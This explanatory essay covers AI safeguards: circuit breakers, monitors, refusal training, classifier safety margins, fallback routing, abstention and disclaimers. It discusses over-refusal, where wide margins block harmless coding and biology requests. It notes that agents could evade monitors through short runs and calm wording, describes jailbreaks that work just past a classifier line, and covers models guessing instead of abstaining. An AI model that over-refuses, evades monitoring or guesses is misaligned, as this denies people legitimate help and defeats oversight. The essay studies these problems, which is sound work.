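All of this depends on the detector's error rates staying the same. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a different model for planning, their monitor's false-alarm rate tripled. If a new model also tripled the retailer's false-alarm rate, to 3% of harmless cases, the breaker set at 10 would go from one needless halt in 100 days to 13 a day. Flags also come in clusters in practice. A new product that customers describe in unusual words might set off dozens in a morning.

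### What an alarm is worth

Developers often compare detectors by an accuracy score averaged over every possible limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) objects that a deployer uses only one limit, and recommends setting a false-alarm budget first, then choosing the limit that catches the most real cases within it. The paper adds that an overall budget can hide a bad result for one group. A 1% false-alarm rate would look fine to the retailer even if most of the false alarms involved customers who write in Spanish.

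An accurate monitor can still do harm if the response to its alarms is poor. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a monitor with a fixed accuracy of 90% can lower an agent's success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35. This range would result, for example, if 50 of 100 attempts were going to fail and the monitor judged 90% of each group correctly. It would then stop and restart 50 attempts, including 5 that would have succeeded. If every restart fails, the agent loses those 5 successes. If 80% of restarts succeed, it gains 40 successes and loses 5, for a net gain of 35.

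Rare failures make needless halts harder to justify. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, derive a break-even rate for a robot that responds to an alarm by resetting and starting again. In simplified form, it is

highest worthwhile false-alarm rate = (failures ÷ successes) × (saving per failure) ÷ (cost of a needless reset)

where the saving is averaged over all failures, including those the monitor misses. In their simulations, even a perfect detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. One real monitor, tuned to 5%, left the robot worse off than if nothing had ever stopped it.

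Kumar and colleagues found the same problem with desktop tasks. At their stricter setting, the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. But when they ended every run at the alarm, using a setting with false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the share of tasks completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3% because those runs were cut short. In another test, they used the alarm to bring in a stronger model to correct the agent, and this rescued 23 of 70 failed tasks. The monitor was nearly useless against quick, confident mistakes, and the researchers warn that an agent trying to avoid detection could keep its runs short and its wording calm.

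The score that triggers a halt also has to be able to fall back below its limit. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) tested a score meant to track "frustration" in coding agents. In all five runs, the score passed its limit between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed above it until the end. Raising the limit only delayed the crossing, because nothing the agents did lowered the score.

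### The safety margin

The tradeoffs are different when a trigger stops one request rather than the whole service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so Fable 5 may refuse to help people find weaknesses in their own code.

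There are two arguments for the margin. First, classifiers are uncertain about borderline requests, so blocking those requests lets fewer dangerous ones through. Second, many jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get a request past a model's safeguards) work only slightly beyond the line the classifier draws. With a wide margin, an attacker who crosses that line reaches material that is still mostly harmless.

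A wide safety margin also disrupts legitimate work. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected the refusals to frustrate users. The classifier it added after the June suspension blocks the reported bypass more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the added protection justifies the disruption. That disruption is easier to defend when the aim is to prevent attacks on power grids than it would be if the aim were to prevent mistaken refunds.

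The retailer could still use the idea on a small scale. A single flag could hold a refund for a clerk to review, while 10 flags in ten minutes could suspend all payments. At six minutes each, reviewing the 300 or so flags a day would take 30 hours, the work of about four full-time staff. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a similar graduated response for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its breakers would first slow particular agents and could eventually pause all but essential activity.

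### Automatic triggers and human judgement

People are poor at spotting rare dangers in a long run of routine approvals. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users before running most commands, and they approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The software site Hyrax reports that in an Anthropic test, human testers shown dangerous commands caught 143 out of 1,053, or 13.6%, while a classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

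Anthropic was justifying a product change, and clicking through prompts is close to the worst job for a human supervisor. The classifier also makes mistakes. According to Anthropic figures cited by Backslash Security, it blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

Automatic triggers are also faster. In March 2020 the stock exchanges halted trading automatically, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same shares, waited to be told on a conference call and then halted trading manually. Its halts came about a minute later each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

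But an automatic trigger responds only to what its designers thought of. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is a serious weakness for agents working in unfamiliar situations, where nobody can list the dangerous events in advance. A clerk reading customers' emails may still notice that something is wrong. *Circuit Breaker* recommends that staff be able to trip a breaker themselves. At the retailer, two similar reports from clerks within an hour could suspend payments, even if the flag count is normal. People are much better at looking into something specific that caught their attention than at approving a thousand prompts.

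### When the evidence goes missing

Most triggers respond to signs of harm. If the retailer's detector crashes, it flags nothing, and the breaker's count stays at zero while the agent goes on paying. A breaker that trips only on too many flags cannot distinguish a crashed detector from a day with nothing to flag.

Too few flags should therefore be a trigger as well. The detector normally produces about 12.6 flags an hour. By the Poisson formula, the chance of an hour with none is e^(−12.6), or about 3 in a million, which would happen by luck roughly once in 30 years. An hour without flags therefore almost certainly means that the detector has failed. But at $800 a minute, waiting an hour could cost $48,000. A faster check is to send the detector a made-up bad refund every minute and raise an alarm if it fails to flag two in a row.

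The stock market's circuit breakers also depend on evidence, in this case the value of the S&P 500, which a computer recalculates every second. The halting system can switch between three feeds of that value. The MWCB Working Group still recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently, in case the original calculation failed.

An agent can also lack evidence that it has permission to act. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested a monitor on an agent that responds to computer incidents and can take destructive steps to fix them. The monitor blocked those steps when a human approval was missing or out of date. It worked as intended in a demonstration of four runs, too few to show how reliable it is.

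The evidence behind a limit can go out of date while every system is running normally. The retailer measured its detector's error rates on one version of the model. If the provider replaces that version overnight, those rates may no longer hold, and the retailer can't tell whether 10 flags is still the right limit. A change of model should therefore trigger a response by itself, perhaps a day in which clerks check a sample of refunds and the retailer works out new limits.

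Halting whenever evidence is missing turns every monitoring fault into an interruption for customers. For the refund agent, a short grace period makes sense, because in ten unmonitored minutes it would normally make 0.1 bad refunds, worth about $4. But if every refund were wrong, the loss would be $8,000, and a thief might disable the detector to exploit that. Capping payouts at $100 a minute until the detector is back would limit the loss over those ten minutes to $1,000 and still let the most urgent refunds through.

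## Making a model refuse, hand over or say it does not know

A circuit breaker on payments stops the refund agent for every customer at once, while a refusal or an abstention blocks only one answer and the agent carries on with the next request.

Refusal and abstention need separate designs. New details from the user can resolve an abstention but should not reverse a refusal. The two also need different fallbacks. A weaker model can often take over a refused request safely because it is less able to help an attacker, but it will probably guess at a question that a stronger model couldn't answer.

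### Training a model to decline

Developers can train the model itself to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with polite refusals, then rewarding it for refusing such requests and helping with the rest. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) object that this makes safety depend on how a request sounds. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two questions about igniting a firework compound from a distance. Both required the same figures, but the model answered the one that read like a technical exercise and refused the blunter one.

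The researchers, who work at OpenAI, proposed judging the answer instead of the request. Their method, *safe completions*, teaches a model to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each response gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

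r = h × s

Dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to a licensed professional might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model therefore gets the highest reward by being as helpful as it safely can. If a customer asks the refund agent for a courier's home address, the agent could decline and offer to open a lost-parcel claim.

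OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and tested it on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 10 percentage points on malicious prompts and 9 on prompts that could serve good or bad ends. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. A better test compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. So the main benefit was more helpful answers. On malicious requests, an automated grader found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the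 extra failures were minor.

Other researchers have since taken a similar approach. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Classifiers and the signal they send

Training leaves the decision to the main model, but a classifier can overrule it before the answer starts or partway through. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The retailer should expect this too, since a customer might forward an email chain containing text that is unrelated to the refund but looks dangerous to a classifier.

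The retailer's program then has to detect the block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response, not an error. One field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and another usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. If the block came before any output, the response contains no text. If it came partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output.

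A program that looks only for errors will miss all of this. The retailer's program might send the customer a blank email and close the case, and a simple circuit breaker would count the exchange as a success. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that a refusal in its managed agent service ends the agent's turn and leaves the session idle. An agent working through complaints overnight could stop at the third one and do nothing more until morning.

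The signal covers only blocks by classifiers. When the main model declines in its own words, the program receives ordinary text and has to recognise the refusal some other way.

### Routing a blocked request to a weaker model

Many blocked requests are harmless, partly because Anthropic builds a safety margin into its classifiers. It sends many blocked requests to a less capable model so that those users aren't left with nothing. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic sent blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that the newest version still does so, while biology requests go to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for access with looser safeguards.

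Anthropic's own apps show a notice explaining the switch and a label identifying the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

Firms that build products on these models have to set up the routing themselves. They can accept Anthropic's recommended fallback or list up to three models to try in order. After a switch, the system may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback for about an hour, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again.

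Routing a request to a second model helps someone with one harmless question, but it can disrupt a long job, because the second model may misread a task that the first had nearly finished. Switching models can also change the error rates that the retailer's circuit breaker relies on, so the retailer's program should record which model handled each case.

Users can adjust to a switch only if they know about it. When Fable 5 launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to an exception. Anthropic said it would not tell users when it made the model less effective for some requests that could help people develop competing AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whose request was affected might blame a bad result on their own idea. The company's help page now lists a narrow set of such requests among those that visibly fall back to another model.

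A model can also end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat apps, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic intended it as a last resort for users who persist with abusive or harmful requests after the model has tried to redirect them, and told the models not to use it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. The user can't add to the closed conversation but can open a new one immediately, so the feature does little to stop a determined attacker.

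### The training method called "circuit breakers"

"Circuit breakers" is also the name of a training method. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that many different jailbreaks lead to similar harmful output, and so to similar representations. If training could disrupt those representations, developers wouldn't need to anticipate every jailbreak.

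They started with two copies of a model, kept one fixed and trained the other. The training used one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations, with a separate loss (a quantity that training tries to reduce) for each:

- **Rerouting loss**, on harmful texts: max(0, cos(original, new))
- **Retain loss**, on ordinary texts: ‖original − new‖

The cosine is 1 when the two copies' representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so reducing the rerouting loss turns harmful representations until they are at right angles to their original direction. The retain loss is the distance between the two copies' representations, so reducing it keeps ordinary representations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the retain loss until the two are equal. When the trained model begins a harmful answer,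 its output tends to turn into incoherent text or a refusal.

Zou and colleagues tested two small models with harmful requests in ten settings, nine of which involved an attack. The average success rate of these requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, while general ability barely changed. However, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3-8B. The work also focused on single exchanges, whereas an attacker can build up to a request over many messages.

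Within weeks of the original results, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that the tests had probably overstated the method's robustness, at least against an attacker who can directly manipulate the model's numerical inputs. Users of a hosted chatbot can't do that, so the finding may matter less for hosted chatbots.

Despite its name, this method permanently changes the model, so there is no limit to trip or switch to reset. Another technique in the same paper is more like a real circuit breaker. A small classifier checks the model's representations as it writes, and the program stops the answer if any word looks harmful. On Llama-3, the better of two such classifiers cut the attacks' average success rate across five settings from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. The attackers in that test didn't know about the classifier, so it might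 do worse against people trying to evade it.

### What needless refusals cost

Even a small rise in the refusal rate can affect many customers. If the refund agent's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, as Llama-3's did, it would turn away another 1,152 of its 28,800 daily customers. Clerks would need about 115 hours a day to help them, at six minutes each.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so people asking about their lab results or studying for an exam got answers from a weaker model. The company defends this by saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the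 classifier on examples based on the new rules. In August 2026 it reported that fallbacks to the weaker model on biology questions had fallen by about 85%.

So the company could avoid most of the original blocks once it had done that work. But a count of fallbacks doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier now misses. The remaining blocks also fall heavily on professional biology researchers and drug developers, since Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 for their work.

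Anthropic's billing gives a rough idea of where it thinks its classifiers are reliable. It charges for some refusals even when the model has produced no output, to make large-scale probing of its safeguards more expensive. These refusals concern biology, the development of competing models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, areas where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output.

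### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether to abstain depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c, and saying "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, c is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%.

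The retailer can estimate *c* from its own costs. Suppose the agent handles customers' questions as well as refunds, and passes any question it can't answer to a clerk. Each right answer saves the clerk six minutes, worth about $4. If each wrong answer costs $36 in corrections and lost goodwill, *c* is 36/4, or 9.

Suppose the agent gets 100 questions and its confidence is accurate. It is 95% confident on 40 of them, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10.

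| Policy | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Score if c = 1 | Score if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 77 | 23 | 23% | 54 | −130 |
| Answer above 50% | 90 | 74 | 16 | 18% | 58 | −70 |
| Answer above 90% | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 20 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 14 errors but loses 36 right answers, which is worthwhile if c is 9 but not if c is 1.

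The rule works only if the agent's confidence is well *calibrated*, meaning it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If it were right on only 70% of the questions where it was 95% confident, the last policy would produce 12 errors, and its score at c = 9 would fall from 20 to −80. The retailer should check the agent's confidence against past cases before relying on it.

### Why tests reward guessing

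Most tests of AI models set *c* to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". In the example above, an agent that always answered would score 77 with 23 errors, while a careful one with a 90% threshold would score 38 with 2 errors. A developer choosing by test score would therefore pick the agent that always answers.

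Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make up plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, after training meant to remove them because developers judge that training by tests that penalise a model for saying it does not know. Some of these errors begin earlier, when a model learns from a huge body of text. A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen the date, preferably often. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say it does not know, but the tests discourage this. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

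The researchers propose test instructions that tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. This is the rule above with c = t/(1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The researchers want this in the main benchmarks because a separate hallucination test would do little good while every well-known ranking still rewarded guessing.

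A stated threshold makes a test fair, but it treats all mistakes alike. The refund agent might reasonably guess which warehouse sent a parcel, but it shouldn't guess whether a recalled heater is safe to use.

### Whether models abstain when they should

In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including many that nobody could answer as asked. One example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give her, but omits her weight. Other questions rest on false premises, ask about events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have.

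Performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical ones. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The researchers also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training had cut abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the same training improves accuracy. Often the model invented information missing from the question. In other cases it expressed doubt in its working but not in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain.

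Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards definite, checkable answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account. They compared the stages of training directly in one series of models. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages and fell in the last one, which rewarded correct answers. They also found that an easy partial remedy was to give models instructions describing when to abstain, which made them do so more often with little increase in needless abstentions.

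The numbers warrant caution. Another AI model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The definition also included some answers with caveats, which are closer to disclaimers. Most importantly, the models included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The incentive to guess remains, though, wherever tests give no credit for abstaining.

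The retailer can run a small version of the test on its own agent. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of their unanswerable questions by deleting the information needed to solve ordinary mathematics problems. The retailer could take 100 settled complaints, remove the photograph or courier record that decided each one, and count how often the agent says it can't tell. The retailer should also include the 100 original complaints, because otherwise an agent that always abstained would get a perfect score.

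### Handing over to a person

An abstention is much more useful if someone else then answers the question. The agent should give the clerk the order, the customer's question, and what it couldn't establish, so that the clerk doesn't have to start again. It should also tell the customer that a person will reply and when.

That promise depends on the clerk having spare time, and more of it than the averages suggest. Suppose cases reach one clerk at random and take six minutes on average, with the usual mix of quick and slow ones. If λ cases arrive an hour and the clerk can handle μ, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait in hours:

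wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

Here μ is 10:

| Cases arriving an hour | Share of the clerk's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |

Clerks who share a queue do better than this, but they still fall behind when cases arrive faster than they can finish them. If the refund agent abstains on 5% of its 1,200 cases an hour, eight clerks can handle the resulting 60. If a confusing new product doubles that to 120, the queue grows by 40 cases an hour, because the clerks can finish only 80. After an eight-hour day, 320 customers are waiting, and the whole team would need four hours to clear the queue even if no new cases came in. Waymo's remote staff fell behind in the same way during the San Francisco power cut.

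With a long queue, silence no longer scores 0. If each unanswered question costs *s*, the agent should answer when

p > (c − s) / (1 + c)

With c at 9 and s at 2, the threshold drops from 90% to 70%. In the earlier example, the agent would then answer 30 more questions and get 6 of them wrong, raising its errors from 2 to 8. The lower threshold may be right for questions about delivery dates, but the extra errors would come when the clerks had the least time to correct them. The retailer should therefore decide in advance which questions the agent may guess at, and keep the 90% threshold for anything that moves money.

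Refusals should not loosen under heavy load, or an attacker could get a dangerous request through by flooding the queue. Anthropic's routing for developers follows this principle by keeping the refusal in place when the weaker fallback model is too busy. The company warns developers to reserve enough capacity on that model, because otherwise their users will get refusals at the busiest times.

When people can't review everything, they need to see the most serious cases first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this when looking for misuse. After each reply, the system asks Claude whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially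 harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 flags, so reviewers depend heavily on the urgency ranking.

The refund agent could rank the cases it abstains on in the same way, putting a customer who reports a burning smell from a heater ahead of one whose socks are late. The retailer should still have a clerk open a few low-ranked cases each day, since an agent that misunderstands a complaint may also misjudge its urgency.

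## Telling a real suspension from a disclaimer

When the refund agent abstains, the customer has to wait for a clerk, whereas a disclaimer lets the customer have the answer at once, with a warning that it may be wrong. A company under pressure to restrict a product may be tempted to add a disclaimer and call it a restriction, because a warning costs almost nothing and a suspension loses business. Five questions help to tell a real suspension from a disclaimer.

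### The five questions

| Question | Disclaimer on the refund agent | Suspension of its payments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system behave differently? | No, it pays the same refunds under a new banner | Yes, the payment service rejects every instruction |
| Can the user get the same output by ignoring the notice? | Yes, by scrolling past it | No, whatever the customer types or clicks |
| Who can lift the restriction? | There is nothing to lift | A named manager, once an engineer has found the fault |
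| Is there a record? | At most, the date someone added the banner | When payments stopped, why, and who restored them |
| Does a fallback exist? | No, because the agent is still working | Clerks take the urgent cases |

The quickest way to check behaviour is to send the system the same request before and after the announcement. If a test complaint that got a refund before the announcement still gets one afterwards, nothing has been suspended, even if the status page lists a suspension.

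A notice works only if the user cooperates, while a suspension has to stop even someone who has read the notice and disagrees with it. One test of a suspension is therefore whether users can get around it, such as through a second button, another app or a new account. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis written for lawmakers by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a case in which a user did. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account after its systems flagged posts about gun violence. Eight months later, in February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI then discovered that the ban had not kept her from opening another account.

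A restriction that the user can lift alone is only advice. A suspension that a company can lift whenever it likes, without telling anyone, is harder to classify. The system has stopped for now, but outsiders have only the company's word for how long that will last. A log of when the suspension began and ended lets someone else check the company's account.

A fallback is evidence that a suspension is real. Suspending a function takes away something people were using, so a company that means it will have planned for those people. If it has made no such plans, either the function mattered to nobody or it is still running. A suspension with no record or fallback can still be real, but it is hard to check, and as the queue grows, someone will be pushed to lift it too soon.

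A warning that requires a click falls between a disclaimer and a suspension. Suppose the refund agent shows "This answer may be wrong. Continue?" and waits for the customer to respond. Its behaviour has changed slightly, but the customer can lift the restriction in a second. Frequent prompts also lose their effect, as Claude Code's did when users approved almost all of them. A confirmation becomes more like a suspension when it requires something the user may not have, such as a second person's approval. If the agent can't pay more than $500 until a clerk agrees, it has suspended large refunds, even though the screen may look much the same.

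### Disappearing medical disclaimers

A company can remove a disclaimer as easily as it added one. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each. They searched the answers for statements that the model was not a medical professional and could not replace one. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

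The decline is probably real, but its starting point is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which many patients would find more useful than "I am an AI". They queried the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any warning that a chat app displays below the conversation.

They ran a similar test on 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the rest of their results. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attached disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, which by itself would put the average near 10%.

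Even the 2022 model gave its warnings unevenly. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone. Across the image tests, models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. That might mean developers drop warnings as they grow more confident in their models, or just that newer models are both more accurate and less cautious. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes an outside researcher, Pat Pataranutaporn, who suggests a commercial motive, because people who see no warning worry less about false advice and use the product more.

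Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer suited to the seriousness of the question. These disclaimers would protect patients only if people act on them.

### Whether warnings change what people do

In an early experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had people look up medical information with a search engine built on a language model. Some of its wrong answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, and others expressed it impersonally. The first-person wording reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

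General warnings have done worse. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses equally well. After choosing one, each student received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other and could then switch. Half the students saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

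The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect, though, because the odds ratio of 1.09 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a warning, that interval corresponds to about 8% to 32% switching with one. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people typically gave advice in earlier studies, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. A patient who believes everything a chatbot says might respond differently. Because both diagnoses were reasonable, the trial measured how far students followed the AI but not how often it misled them.

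*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a smaller survey, found no clear effect of where the warning appeared. Its 52 participants read short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Average scores ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5. Passages with no disclaimer still averaged 3.12, so the participants were evidently poor judges of what had influenced them. One person said that a disclaimer had increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

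These results fit a wider pattern. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. People relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or when the answers visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The reviewers caution that most studies measured only people's final decisions, so it's often unclear whether a warning failed to raise doubt or raised doubt that people didn't act on.

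One likely reason for the difference is that a warning on every answer doesn't show which answers to check. In the abstention example, an agent that answers all 100 customer questions gets 23 wrong. A customer service team that checked 30 answers at random would find about 7 of the errors. If the agent marked the 30 answers in which it was least confident and the team checked those, it would find 15. The marks would be less useful if the agent's confidence were poorly calibrated.

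### The case for disclaimers

Disclaimers have advantages. A company can add one in an afternoon, without a classifier, extra staff or any risk of blocking the wrong people. Disclaimers also leave the decision with the user, which matters when the user bears the risk. An adult who wants help understanding a blood test may reasonably prefer an imperfect answer to none. Fable 5's original biology block sent such people to a weaker model because of a danger that had little to do with them. The better experiments also suggest that specific, well-placed expressions of doubt reduce over-reliance.

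These arguments are much weaker when someone other than the user bears the risk. A person who asks a chatbot to undress a classmate in a photograph can read the warning, understand it and carry on, and the classmate never sees it. The problem is milder with the refund agent, where a customer who receives $40 too much has no reason to act on a banner about errors.

A disclaimer may not protect the company much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

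### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots hold long, personal conversations with people who may come to depend on them. Twelve US states passed thirteen statutes on these chatbots in eighteen months. According to Perez, each statute requires the operator to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have a protocol for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also ban messages meant to talk users out of taking a break. But an operator can comply with all thirteen statutes without ever ending a conversation.

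California's S.B. 243, which the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced in October 2025, combines a rule that works like a refusal with measures closer to a disclaimer. The rule bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, so it changes what the chatbot does. Under the other measures, a user in distress receives a crisis line's details but can go on typing, and a user the operator knows to be a child gets a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. The law does require a record, through annual reports to the state from July 2027, and the crisis line is a fallback of sorts, but the user can ignore both the referral and the reminder.

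A newer California law, which is not among the thirteen, goes further for children. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill that the legislature passed sets default time limits that only a parent can change, so a child can't dismiss them as they could a reminder. It also requires independent audits and, when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, notice to a parent. To make sure the limits reach children, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*.

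### The PAUSE Act

California also considered silencing the chatbot, for adults as well as children. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the text of the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, as amended on 14 April 2026. It would have worked in stages:

1. The operator monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression", a statement that in context reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.
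2. At the first one, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, gives the details of the 988 crisis line, and warns that a second within 72 hours will start a pause.
3. At the second, the chatbot stops conversing. The user sees a fixed message and links to call, text or chat with the crisis line.
4. The pause lasts until a person working for the operator has read the exchange in context, decided what to do and written down why.

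This passes all five parts of the test, although the user could still open a different company's chatbot. The bill passed the Assembly but did not become law. It stalled in the Senate, where its author had three committee hearings cancelled in June.

The main objection to such a pause is that silence could harm someone in crisis. The person may have turned to a chatbot at three in the morning because nobody else was awake, and may take the silence as another rejection. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes research that lists constant availability and freedom from judgement among the things people value in these chatbots, sometimes when they have little access to human support. The warning that another honest message will end the conversation could also lead the person to stop being honest, and then neither the chatbot nor the operator can tell how much danger they are in.

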